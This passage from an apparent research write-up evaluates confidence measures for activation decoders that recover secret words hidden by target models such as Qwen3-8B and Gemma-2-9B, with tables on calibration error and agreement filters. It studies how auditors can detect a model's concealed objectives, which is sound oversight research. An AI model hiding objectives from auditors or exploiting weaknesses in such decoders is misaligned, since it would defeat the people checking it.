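- The probability it gives to the label "very high" when it has to choose among five levels of confidence.
- Forced choice, in which they score all 20 candidate words and take the probability of the best one.

To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. They also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

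| Measure | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, Qwen3-8B | Right answers ranked above wrong, Qwen3-8B | Highest calibration error on any of the four oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written word | 41.4% | 25.5% | 0.84 | 25.5% |
| Agreement, temperature 1 | 40.2% | 5.7% | 0.83 | 17.7% |
| Written number | 41.4% | 58.2% | 0.52 | 78.3% |
| Probability of "very high" | 41.4% | 42.5% | 0.81 | 42.5% |
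| Forced choice | 64.6% | 7.8% | 0.94 | 13.1% |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another, asked about a model hiding the word "blue", reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, although its samples agreed 75% of the time on the right answer and 10% on the wrong one. The researchers recovered much of the missing signal by reading the probabilities of the five labels, so the oracles had some information about their own uncertainty that their written scores didn't include.

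On Qwen3-8B, agreement among sampled answers was far better calibrated than the probability of the written word, but the two measures ranked answers about equally well. On Gemma-2-9B, the word's probability was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 3.7% compared with 17.7% for agreement. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.75 made the answers more varied and cut the error for agreement to 4.0%. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

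With more labelled cases, one can adjust almost any measure until its calibration error is low, but a low error can be misleading. After adjustment on half the Qwen3-8B cases, the written number had an error of about 1% on the other half, because the adjustment mostly replaced it with the oracle's average accuracy. The number still didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also transferred poorly to new words. The adjusted probability of the written word had an error of about 2% on test cases with the same words as the adjustment cases, and about 13% on those with different words.

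Forced choice gave the highest accuracy and the best ranking on every oracle. Of the Qwen3-8B oracle's wrong free-text answers, 98% named none of the 20 words. It wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, and in 40% of these cases forced choice found the hidden word. So the oracle had often extracted the word without reporting it. However, forced choice needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have. It also can't abstain, because the probabilities add up to 100% over the list even if the right answer isn't on it.

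Every target model in this comparison was hiding one of the 20 words. The results therefore show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones when there is a hidden word to find, but they don't show how the oracles respond to a model that isn't hiding a word.

### When the samples agree on a guess

Agreement measures how concentrated a decoder's answers are. It can't show whether the activation or the base rate concentrated them. The persona example shows how much this matters when a user samples ten answers on a blank activation and keeps those with at least 80% agreement:

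| Decoder's answers on a blank | Chance of passing the filter | Share of passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Each persona 25% of the time, matching the labels | 0.2% | 25% |
| "Butler" 70% of the time, matching the labels | 38% | 70% |
| "Butler" 98% of the time, after reward training on the same labels | 99.9% | 70% |

The filter removes nearly all the guesses when they are evenly spread. When 70% of the blanks are butlers, more than a third get through, and after reward training, nearly all do. If the user then studies conversations in which butlers are rare, the samples agree just as often, but the answer is usually wrong.

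Real oracles behave this way in some tests. An oracle that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem would pass any agreement filter. The high calibration error on Gemma-2-9B also came from samples that agreed with each other more often than they were right. The secret-word task tests this problem only mildly, because its 20 words are equally common and a stock answer such as "secret" always counts as wrong.

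Comparing the decoder's answers with those it gives for activations from unrelated texts can expose such a guess. If "butler" comes up in 7 of 10 samples with both the real activation and unrelated ones, the activation has contributed nothing. If an answer has a probability of 90% with the real activation and 25% with unrelated ones, the activation supports it by log₂(0.90/0.25), or about 1.8 bits. This is the same calculation as pointwise V-information, but applied to the decoder's own answer, so it doesn't require a correct label. Ten samples are too few to distinguish 70% from 90% reliably. It is better to read the probabilities directly for short answers and to draw more samples for longer ones.
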